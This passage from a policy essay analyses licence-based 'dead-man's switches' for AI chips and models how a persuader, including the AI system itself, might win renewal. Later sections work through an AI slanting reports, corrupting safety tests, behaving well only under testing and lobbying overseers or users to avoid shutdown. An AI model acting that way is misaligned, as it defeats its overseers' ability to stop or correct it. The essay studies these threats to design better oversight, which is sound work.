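of the chip. In computer security, defenders usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one success. Petrie argues that the large number of blocks reverses this, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic they sit beside. The design is meant to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking ten thousand chips or more. A government that physically possesses the chips and doesn't mind being caught is a harder opponent, which Petrie treats as an ambition rather than a minimum.

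The allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so nobody can restart the chip without asking the authorizer again. But the allowance counts operations instead of hours, so a chip left idle with its power on keeps its remaining allowance. A permission meant to end on a particular date would also need a trustworthy clock.

### How long a refused cluster keeps running

When an authority refuses a new licence, a chip keeps running until it has used up its remaining allowance. If that allowance is *A* operations and the chip performs *r* operations per second, it will run for *A*/*r* more seconds.

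Suppose a company is training a model on 20,000 locked chips at full speed, and each licence covers twelve hours of work. Petrie assumes about this pace, two licences per block per day, in one of his calculations. The company loads new licences at 6 a.m. on Monday. At 9 a.m. a safety test produces an alarming result, and the authority decides to stop signing licences. The company sends in its next batch of nonces and gets no licences back. At 6 p.m. the licences it loaded that morning run out and the cluster stops, nine hours after the decision. Some blocks may halt slightly before others, but even a few halted blocks make a chip's results faulty.

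The delay grows with the size of the license. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives an example license worth 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, it would last

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

With that license, the same cluster would run until about 1:30 a.m. on the following Monday. The 2024 design also lets chips store spare licenses so that work doesn't have to pause. If each chip had one spare, the cluster would run until Sunday evening of the second week. Petrie suggests that regulators could limit such stockpiles by requiring proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they issue more.

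Refusing to renew a licence limits how long a system can run after people lose confidence in it, but it is too slow to interrupt an attack in progress. The company would still need a way to order an immediate stop.

### Who signs, what the meter counts and what keeps running

In offline licensing, a chip checks its licence by itself, with no network connection. The licence could arrive by email or on a storage device. Petrie's 2024 version needs no new hardware, only an update to firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that oversees everything going in and out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for blocking very large training runs that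 includes offline licensing, export controls and chip registries.

| Proposal | Who signs | What the meter counts | What still runs after a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing (Petrie, 2024) | One or more regulators | Clock cycles | Nothing on that chip |
| FlexHEGs (Petrie and colleagues) | Anyone from a single government to a majority of a group of governments | Whatever the rules specify, such as the computing used to train a model | Possibly a set of small or approved uses |
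| Pause button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | A national regulator or treaty body | Arithmetic operations | Nothing, or the chip at a much lower speed |

Petrie's 2024 paper rules out chip makers as signers, since they would have reasons to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a licence, but says they could deliver licences that a regulator had approved. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats the company selling the chips as the default "governor", his word for whoever grants permission, but says other arrangements are possible and perhaps better. He would require large clusters to get regular permission from a remote governor, and several governors could share the power to sign. The chips will run for whoever controls the signing key, whatever the law says about who decides, and *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, locates authority over the system in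 the key.

The choice of meter determines what a licence limits. Petrie's 2024 paper uses clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track time closely. Counting arithmetic operations would better measure the size of a training run, but a company could split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit, so the switch would also need checks across many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible meters, including energy use and data transfers, and suggests combining several to make tampering harder.

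Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG chips could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", which they liken to a bill of rights for chip owners. It might always allow clusters too small to be dangerous, or particular AI models that authorities had declared safe. This would limit the power of whoever issues licences, but it would also weaken the dead-man's switch, because an approved model would keep running after every other permission had lapsed. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that irrevocable approval is risky because a model's dangers may emerge long after its release. They also warn that nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole in it might be permanent.

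Rules on flexHEG chips could expire too. The second processor might require a firmware update every three months, for example, and block the chip if none arrived. An authority could then retire outdated rules without having to locate the chips.

Stopping a chip completely also stops everything else running on it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects to full-chip kill switches for this reason and proposes slowing down AI work only when necessary. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests that later security blocks could license particular model weights or tasks. An authority could then let one AI model's licence lapse while a hospital's scheduling software kept running in the same data centre.

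### What a chip lock can't do

A firmware update could add the licence requirement to some chips already sold. Public documents suggest that the H100 already has all the security features that Petrie's 2024 design needs, and governments could compel owners to install the update or make it a condition of the warranty. Chips without those features would remain unlocked. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts a long transition in which much of the world's computing power stays outside any such regime, though that share would shrink as new chips replace old ones. Manufacturers also keep adding to the stock of unlocked chips, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.

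*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chips scattered among many small owners would be hard to bring back under control. It suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage these buyers to rent computing power over the internet, which would keep the chips in a few large data centers.

Locking one chip does not stop a copy of the model from running on an unlocked one. FlexHEGs could make such copies useless by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips could read them. Model locking, part of the pause-button proposal, would similarly keep a trained model encrypted until an outside body approves its release. Neither method can retrieve models that people have already downloaded.

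Petrie and colleagues expect that flexHEGs could govern only the AI development that uses the most computing power, because determined people will always find some unlocked chips. A lapsed licence would therefore be most effective against a system that needs thousands of chips at once. A copy that escaped to a few hundred unlocked chips would keep running, though perhaps more slowly or in fewer instances.

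A broken cable has the same effect as a refusal to renew the licence. To prevent needless shutdowns, Petrie proposes that licences last for days and that operators have backup routes, such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. Each extra day a licence lasts also gives a refused system another day to run. Even a saboteur who couldn't unlock the chips could disable them permanently by destroying every copy of the signing key, so Petrie wants encrypted backups in several places.

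Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, however secure the chip itself was. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign each licence jointly, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft could not unlock all of them.

**Automatic licenses.** If the 20,000 chips in the example each had 10,000 security blocks, and each block needed two licenses a day, the authority would need software to sign the 400 million licenses required daily. Petrie (2024) expects owners to automate most of the reporting and license entry, and suggests that the regulator's system could immediately sign requests from chips it had approved in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that approvals "could be automatic under normal conditions", with refusals for high-risk cases such as a chip that has moved to a prohibited country.

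If software signs new licences unless someone objects, the chips again run by default, because the renewal comes from a program, as a heartbeat signal does, rather than from a person.

As with a heartbeat signal, the remedy is to let the software sign licences only while an official's recent permission is valid. Once that permission lapsed, the chips would stop within hours, when their last small licences ran out. But the chips can't enforce this, because a valid licence proves only that someone or something used the key. Outside auditors would have to check that a person made the decision.

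### What exists in late 2026

The closest commercial product appears to be Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a licensing system already in use. Customers buy licenses that unlock extra features on certain Intel processors. This shows that a company can control a chip's functions after selling it. But the licenses exist to earn money from cooperative customers, so they don't show whether such controls would withstand a government or an AI system trying to get around them.

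Nobody has publicly shown a working chip of the kind the proposals describe. In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a firmware proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms and still classed on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. It cites an estimate of eighteen months to four years for development, plus four more years for enough of the chips to come into use. Work that began in earnest in April 2026 would therefore produce useful results between late 2031 and 2034.

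Ansari also compares the designs. Petrie's scattered blocks gain strength from their number but have no single protective shell. A flexHEG's enclosure is easier to harden, but the whole design depends on one processor, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip. Adapting the usage counters that chips already have would be cheapest and weakest, so Ansari recommends it only for domestic rules that companies are willing to follow. For international agreements, Ansari argues, governments should aim for a chip that shows when somebody has tampered with it, as nuclear inspections are meant to detect cheating, and shouldn't expect one that is tamper-proof.

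AI companies are also building other ways to stop AI systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, describes OpenAI's new procedure for an AI agent that appears to be doing something dangerous. Once an automated monitor raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within thirty minutes that the alarm was false. As with a dead-man's switch, the default is to stop, but only after the monitor has raised an alarm.

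Proposals for expiring licences have come mostly from people concerned with export controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that a chip could disable itself if its licence expired or if it could not confirm that it was where it should be. The measure is meant to make smuggling less worthwhile, not to be perfectly secure. The Chip Security Act, a related but weaker proposal in Congress, would require makers or exporters of advanced chips sold abroad to have some way of checking whether the chips had been illegally diverted. The Commerce Department would choose the method, which could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a signal that reveals the chip's approximate location.

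The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Even if they were right, they were talking about tracking chips, which is easier than making them stop.

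In November, lawmakers were considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export-control bills to the defense bill, probably including the Chip Security Act.

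*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism for verifying diversion. The bill would not create a dead-man's switch, because it requires only verification, so a chip could report that it was in the wrong country and keep computing.

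## What a persuader must achieve under each default

Even if a chip lock could reliably stop any AI system whose permission had lapsed, a persuader, such as the system itself or a company that profits from it, could still try to talk the renewing authority into granting another term. With expiry, the persuader can no longer win just because the overseers do nothing. How much harder that makes the task depends largely on how often overseers never consider whether the system should keep running.

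### A model of attention

A small model can put numbers on the difference. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Three probabilities describe the overseers during one term:

- *a* is the chance that they examine whether the system should keep running;
- *q* is the chance that they favor running if they do examine it;
- *r* is the chance that they sign a renewal anyway if they don't examine it.

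A system that runs by default keeps running if nobody examines it, or if the overseers examine it and are satisfied:

(1 − *a*) + *aq*.

A system that stops by default keeps running if the overseers examine it and are satisfied, or if they sign without looking:

*aq* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

The effect of the reversal is the difference between the two, (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), which is the chance that nobody looks and nobody signs.

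Suppose the overseers examine the question 60 percent of the time and favor running in half of those cases, so *a* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5. A system that runs by default then has a 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 chance of continuing. A system that needs renewal has only a 0.3 chance if overseers never sign without examining the question. But if they sign in 80 percent of the cases they don't examine, its chance rises to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. Reversing the default then lowers the persuader's chance by 8 percentage points instead of 40, so the value of a dead-man's switch depends heavily on how often overseers sign without looking.

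Expiry takes away only the cases where the persuader would have won because nobody was looking, so the difference between the two defaults doesn't depend on *q*. A persuader who gets better at convincing attentive overseers, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9, gains 24 percentage points under either default.

It also limits what persuasion can do. If nobody signs carelessly, even a persuader who convinces every attentive overseer keeps the system running only 60 percent of the time, because no overseer is paying attention the other 40 percent. To do better, the persuader must first get the overseers' attention.

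When a system runs by default, attention can only hurt the persuader, because officials might order a stop only if they examine the system. Under renewal, more attention helps the persuader if attentive officials are more likely to renew (*q*) than inattentive ones (*r*), and hurts if they are less likely. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and the chance that officials pay attention (*a*) rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If inattentive officials never sign, the chance of renewal rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If they sign 80 percent of the time, it falls from 0.62 to 0.56. A persuader facing careless officials therefore does best when renewal is dull, with a long form, familiar wording and a deadline in a busy week.

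A drawback in the model is that lapses through neglect stop safe systems as well as unsafe ones, because nobody has checked which are which. If 70 of every 100 systems are safe and 40 lapse because nobody looked, about 28 of those 40 would be safe.

Its weakest assumption is that *a* and *q* stay the same when the default changes. Overseers who can stop a system at any time usually look at it because something has gone wrong, so they are probably hard to satisfy. A renewal date makes them look even when nothing has gone wrong, which probably raises *a* and may also raise *q*.

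### Absent votes

The effect of inattention is easier to see in a committee, because an absence has the same result as a vote for the default. Suppose a board needs votes from three of its five members to do anything. It then needs three votes to stop a system that runs by default, or to renew one that stops by default.

With two members away, three remain. When the system runs by default, the persuader needs to win over just one of them, because the other two can't issue a stop order. Under renewal, the persuader needs to win over all three.

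The table also gives the chance of success if the persuader has an even chance with each member and the members decide independently.

| Members present | Needed when running by default | Chance | Needed under renewal | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 50% | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 69% | 3 | 31% |
| 3 | 1 | 88% | 3 | 13% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | Impossible | 0% |

When every member is present, the default makes no difference. If the system runs by default, each absence helps a persuader who wants to keep it running, so the persuader would gain from keeping members away, for instance by crowding their calendars. If the system stops unless renewed, each absence hurts that persuader and helps anyone who wants the system off, including a competitor.

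Real members don't decide independently, because they read the same file and an AI system can give all of them its best argument. Suppose that argument has an even chance of convincing everyone and otherwise convinces no one. The system's chance of success is then 50 percent under both defaults, whether three, four or five members attend. Requiring more signatures therefore protects less against one very good argument than the table suggests. It protects better if members see different evidence or hear from different critics.

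### The burden of proof

The burden of proof is how sure overseers must be that a system is safe before they let it run. People tend to confuse it with the default, because a rule that makes a company apply for renewal usually also makes the company prove its system is safe. But a legislature can set the two separately. It could make permits expire every year and tell officials to renew the permit of any system that is probably safe. It could also let systems run indefinitely and require inspectors to stop any system unless they were at least 90 percent sure it was safe.

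*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies what a persuader can achieve against a rational decision-maker who knows the persuader is biased. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge initially believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests and witnesses to use but must report the results honestly.

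If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation, one that indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it indicates guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows these rates, sees a 50 percent chance of guilt in each of the 60, and convicts them all.

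If a board takes the judge's place and starts out 70 percent sure that an AI system is safe, it already meets a 50 percent bar. The persuader needs no evidence and would be foolish to offer any that might lower the board's confidence.

If the bar is 90 percent, the persuader needs a test that can raise the board's belief. Honest evidence may raise or lower a rational person's belief, but the average over all possible results must equal the starting belief. The persuader's best test therefore takes the board to exactly 90 percent when the system passes and to zero when it fails. If *p* is the chance of passing, then

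0.9*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 0.7, so *p* = 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

Such a test passes every safe system and about 26 percent of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, the board renews 70 that are safe and about 8 that are not. A test that always revealed the truth would renew only the 70, so the persuader gains only the renewal of about 8 unsafe systems by choosing the test. Raising the bar to 99 percent would cut that number to less than one.

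None of this depends on whether the permission expires. Kamenica and Gentzkow use "default action" to mean what the judge would do without new evidence, and it follows from the judge's beliefs, not from a rule. An overseer who, like their judge, always decides, and who always examines the case and applies the 90 percent bar, would stop the system on the same evidence under either rule, by issuing a stop order if permission continues automatically or by refusing renewal if it expires. The expiry rule matters only when the overseer fails to examine the case.

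The next table puts the two models together, giving the persuader's best chance of keeping the system running if nobody signs carelessly.

| | Bar of 50% | Bar of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by default, examined 60% of the time | 100% | 87% |
| Stops by default, examined 60% of the time | 60% | 47% |
| Either default, always examined | 100% | 78% |

Changing the default so that permission expires lowers the persuader's chance of success by 40 points in both columns, though an expiry date achieves little in an office where overseers always look. Raising the bar lowers that chance by 13 points when overseers look 60 percent of the time and by 22 points when they always look, so a strict bar achieves little in an office that rarely examines anything.

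The 78 percent figure depends on the assumption that the persuader must report results honestly. An AI system might tamper with the test or behave well only while being tested. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption with the example of a political leader who wants a firm to invest. A central bank usually publishes the report that the leader announced in advance. But sometimes the leader influences the bank to release whatever message the leader likes, and the firm can't tell which has happened.

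The same idea applies to the board. Suppose an AI system can corrupt some fraction of its safety tests, and a corrupted test always reports a pass. If the fraction is above about 26 percent, even a perfect test in the remaining cases can't bring a rational board to 90 percent confidence, so the board should always refuse. The system would then do better if it could prove that it had no influence over the tests. But the board has to know roughly how often the system can corrupt a test, and if it guesses too low, it will renew systems it should refuse.

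### Do defaults really change decisions?

The attention model assumes that people often leave a question alone, and that what happens then depends on the default. The most famous evidence concerns organ donation. In 2003, the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared eleven European countries. As Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) recount in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, about 98 percent of people counted as consenting in the seven countries that presumed consent unless a person objected, compared with about 15 percent in the four where people had to sign up.

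Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined they had just moved to a new state. When the state assumed they were not donors, 42 percent chose to donate. When it assumed they were, 82 percent stayed donors. Of those who had to choose without a default, 79 percent chose to donate. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort can't explain much of the gap.

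More registered consent doesn't necessarily mean more donated organs. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations by about 16 percent, but they compared countries that differ in many other ways. Dallacker and colleagues followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched to presumed consent. Donations were already rising by almost 3 percent a year, and the switch produced no further increase. *Crowding out effects of opt-out defaults*, covering countries that switched between 2000 and 2023, found only a small rise in deceased donors, which could have been due to chance.

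The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) is more favorable to presumed consent, but it treats the policy as one influence among many and recommends investing in hospitals' capacity to recover organs. Dallacker and colleagues object that earlier before-and-after studies didn't allow for the existing upward trend. Their own study had usable data for only five of the 39 countries with presumed consent.

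Even when someone is on the organ donor register, doctors have to identify them as a donor, and their family often has to agree. A default that changes only who is on the register leaves those obstacles in place. Letting an AI's permission expire has the same weakness if the system doesn't stop automatically, because someone still has to shut it down.

Defaults have a large average effect across many kinds of decisions. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. When the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points. They also checked whether journals had favored impressive results and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing.

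The effect varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones. They also worked better when people took the default as a recommendation, or as the way things already were.

That last finding is a problem for a dead-man's switch. In most of the experiments, the default was also the state that a person would naturally see as normal. With an expiring permission, the legal default is that the system stops, but the system is already running and people depend on it. An official may therefore see a lapse as a drastic change and a signature as leaving things alone. The experiments probably overstate how strongly a legal default of stopping would discourage officials from renewing.

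They may also overstate it because officials have time. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, that varied how long people had to decide. Defaults had more influence when time was short and little or none when people had longer. This fits the attention model, in which a default doesn't influence someone who considers the question. We can therefore learn little from hurried shoppers about a board with a month to read a file.

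### Requiring an answer

A renewal rule can change the default and also make people answer by a certain date. One large American financial company unintentionally tested the effect of such a deadline. Until November 1997, it gave new employees 30 days to return a form on which they chose whether to join its 401(k), a retirement savings plan to which the employer also contributes. It then switched to a telephone system that let employees call to join whenever they wished.

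In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues compared people hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to return the form, with people hired in the same months of 1998, who could join by calling. After three months, 69 percent of the 1997 group had joined, against 41 percent of the 1998 group. The gap narrowed to 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The 1998 group took about thirty months to reach the level that the 1997 group had reached in three.

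By default, employees in both groups were not enrolled, although the company hadn't told the first group this. Only about 5 percent failed to return the form, which arrived with other legally required papers, and the personnel department sent reminders.

The figures roughly fit the attention model. If 95 percent of the first group considered the question and 69 percent joined, about 73 percent of those who considered it said yes. If the second group felt the same way about saving, about 56 percent of its members must have considered the question within three months for 41 percent to enroll. That is close to the 60 percent assumed earlier, though pension enrollment is a poor guide to how often a regulator looks at an AI system.

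The comparison is imperfect because the company replaced paper enrollment with telephone enrollment when it dropped the deadline, and Carroll and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. Employees who missed the original deadline also expected to wait until January to enroll, which may have hurried some into joining, but that can't explain a gap that lasted well over a year. Other changes, such as letting employees borrow from their accounts, made the plan more attractive to the later group and probably narrowed the gap.

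Requiring an answer raised enrollment because most employees favored saving. If most officials favor renewal, requiring them to answer will likewise produce more renewals than letting permissions lapse when they do nothing. If the officials are right, fewer safe systems will stop by accident. But a deadline with reminders will also remove much of the protection that the stopping default gave against officials who never examine the system. The remaining protection will depend on how well they examine it.

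Automatic enrollment, which signs up employees unless they object, has an even stronger initial effect. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2005) describes three firms where more than 85 percent of employees took part when enrolled automatically. Without automatic enrollment, 26 to 43 percent had joined after six months, and 57 to 69 percent after three years.

Later work found that much of the benefit fades. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that began enrolling employees automatically, raising their contributions automatically, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Data from the first year of employment, which early studies usually relied on, implied that saving would rise by 2.6 percent of income. After allowing for people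 who would have joined anyway, left their jobs, opted out or withdrew their savings, the researchers estimated a long-run rise of 0.6 percent of income.

Their figures for the automatic increases are the closest this research comes to repeated renewal. In a larger group of 21 firms, 43 percent of employees accepted the increase on the first scheduled date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third. A default that recurs on a known date seems to hold fewer people each time, as more of those who dislike it get around to overriding it. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, acceptance stayed at about 60 percent in each of the first three years. Choi and colleagues suggest that each date may have been more noticeable to the employees in their own sample.

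Officials who want an AI system to keep running must renew its permission, because it stops by default. They may forget the first time, but by the third they may have a reminder, a template and a deputy willing to handle the renewal.

### Winning more than once

A persuader who wins a renewal has to win another one next term. If a system has a 95 percent chance of renewal each month and every month is independent of the others, its chance of lasting a year is

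0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

This is the best argument for short terms, but it is weaker than it looks because the monthly decisions are not independent. The same officials consider the same question each time, with mostly the same evidence. Suppose that 90 percent of boards would always renew and the other 10 percent would refuse half the time. The chance of a first renewal is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, but the chance of twelve in a row is about 0.90. Nearly all the refusals come in the first few months, and a system still running after that almost certainly faces a board that always renews.

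Twelve renewals are close to twelve independent tests only if something changes between them, such as the officials, the evaluations or what people know about the system. Letting a refused system reapply also helps the persuader. If the system can apply again the next month, and the persuader has a 30 percent chance each time, the chance of winning at least one of three applications is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

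Persuading overseers could become harder over time if they learned to distrust a persuader that had misled them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn such distrust from experience in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered thirty questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the researchers measured how often people followed its advice.

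When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed the adviser that was always wrong 48 percent of the time and the one that was always right 38 percent. People didn't work out from conversation alone that the adviser was misleading them.

Trust started high and fell only when people saw mistakes. A good record also helped AI advisers more than it helped human ones. In one exchange, an adviser that had been right four times in a row talked a participant out of a correct answer on the fifth question. The first experiment used 123 university students and questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Overseers of an AI system rarely get such clear feedback. A safe system and one that is dangerous only in rare circumstances will both have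 uneventful months. An overseer who treats each of those months as proof of safety gives the dangerous system a good record, which can make it more persuasive.

### A persuader with an audience

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest measurement of AI persuasion so far. Its four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, compared AI models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader and then rated their agreement again.

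The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

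The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. Unrestricted, the AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half, it did no better than they did.

The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims the AI could make, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when it was restricted. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people who had heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

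The effect extended to charitable giving. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while the professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence, although their firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had vanished. When a system runs by default, the persuader can't easily predict when overseers will think about stopping it, so the effect of a single conversation may have faded by the time they do. Under a renewal rule, the date is public, and a persuader can make its case the week before.

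These participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and they had no duty to get the answer right. A safety official would know more and have more at stake. But the AI's lead was only somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that AI persuaded best in long exchanges dense with information, which people may not seek out on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same doubt.

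A renewal rule could remove that doubt by giving officials a duty to engage. In the attention model, the renewal date then raises both *a* and *q*. Suppose that under a stop order rule, as before, overseers look 60 percent of the time and favor running in half of those cases, so the system continues 70 percent of the time. Under a renewal rule, suppose reminders make them look 95 percent of the time, and long discussions with the system lead them to approve it in 80 percent of those cases. The chance of renewal is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, even if nobody signs carelessly, so the system is more likely to keep running than under the stop order rule. If overseers look 95 percent of the time, the persuader is worse off under renewal only when *q* is below about 0.74.

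An expiry rule does not require the system to speak to the people who decide whether to renew its permission. They could decide from test results and a short written case, and hear from someone whose job is to argue for refusal. The system is harder to exclude from the decision if these officials use it, or a copy of it, to summarize the evidence.

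## How a renewal deadline changes the AI system's incentives

An AI system that helps officials prepare its own renewal file may have a stake in the outcome. That is the starting point of the main objection to a dead-man's switch for AI, which is that a deadline gives the system a standing reason to work on its overseers. The argument has four steps:

1. The system prefers to keep running, in the sense that it chooses actions that keep it running.
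2. If it runs by default, it only has to avoid provoking a stop order, and most of the time nobody is considering one.
3. If it stops by default, it stops at the end of each term unless someone decides in its favor.
4. It therefore has a reason to influence the renewing authority in every term, even when nothing has gone wrong.

### The motive in numbers

Suppose another term is worth 100 to a system and stopping is worth nothing. The system can influence its overseers, for instance by slanting the reports they read, but this uses time and computing worth 5 that it would otherwise spend on its task.

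Suppose an AI system values continuing to run at 100 and would give up 5 to influence its overseers, which would remove the risk of being stopped. If the system runs by default and faces a 2 percent risk of a stop order, influencing them gains it 0.02 × 100 = 2. That is less than 5, so it leaves them alone. If it needs renewal and faces a 10 percent risk of refusal, the gain is 0.10 × 100 = 10, so it has an incentive to influence them.

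A stricter authority gives the system more reason to try to influence it. Influence would be worth up to 30 if the authority refused 30 percent of applications, but very little if it refused 1 percent. Careless signing, the main weakness of renewal in the attention model, at least gives the system little reason to corrupt the signers.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved a general version for an agent that can pay a cost to make a shutdown less likely. Let *V* be the value of running, *c* the cost of influence, *p* the chance of continuing without it and *d* the amount by which it raises that chance. The agent will pay for influence if shutdown is worth less to it than

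(*V* − *c*) − (*p*/*d*)*c*.

This threshold is 95 − (0.98/0.02) × 5 = −150 for the stop order and 95 − (0.90/0.10) × 5 = 50 for the renewal. A system that valued stopping at zero would therefore interfere with the renewal but not with the stop order. If it valued stopping at 60, it would interfere with neither.

The first step of the objection is open to doubt. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an argument for that step by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who imagine an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Either room leaves it with further moves and shutdown leaves it with none, so for most goals the best policy avoids shutdown. But this result averages over many possible goals, and developers don't pick goals at random. Training can also carry over to new cases. As Thorstad points out, someone who has learned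 not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino one merely because the case is new. Renewals would happen on a schedule, so developers could include many of them in training.

Leading models have resisted shutdown in some tests, although clearer instructions often prevented this. These results justify taking the objection seriously, but not assuming that every system would resist.

### The same motive under a stop order

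A system that runs by default can also have a motive to win over its overseers. The example's 2 percent chance of a stop order covers one term. Over ten terms, the chance of at least one stop order is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If the system had to finish a ten-term job to get its 100, and one investment of 5 could win over its overseers for the whole period, the investment would be worth making. The deadline therefore changes the system's incentives most when influence wears off quickly.

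A renewal deadline would probably change how an AI system tries to influence its overseers. A system trying to avoid a stop order gains most from hiding problems, since overseers who see nothing wrong will leave it running. If it needs renewal, it has to win a favorable decision, so it gains from arguing for one. The definition of shutdown avoidance in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes arguments such a system might make, about transition risks, sunk costs, lost institutional memory and users who depend on the system. Each of these could appear in an honest renewal file, and some would be true. They count as avoidance when the system raises them to keep itself running, but a reader can't tell that motive from the file.

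The deadline also rewards good conduct. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) counts an agent as resisting shutdown if it avoids early shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. If the system in the example could remove the risk of refusal by fixing a real fault at a cost of 3, it would do that rather than slant its reports at a cost of 5. The deadline's effect therefore depends largely on whether fixing faults costs the system less than hiding them.

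### A known date and a known channel

Overseers can discourage the system from trying to influence the renewal decision. A stop order might come from anyone who notices a problem, so a system trying to prevent one might seek to influence any of its users at any time. A renewal has a set date, a file and a short list of people who sign it, so auditors can log every message between the system and those people, or forbid contact altogether. If that raised the downside of influence from 5 to 12, the 10 percent risk would no longer justify it.

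An AI system can try to influence the renewal decision long before the deadline and outside the official channel. The Second Bank of the United States, for example, campaigned in public to get its charter renewed. An AI system with millions of users might be able to influence the decision through them, without contacting the officials.

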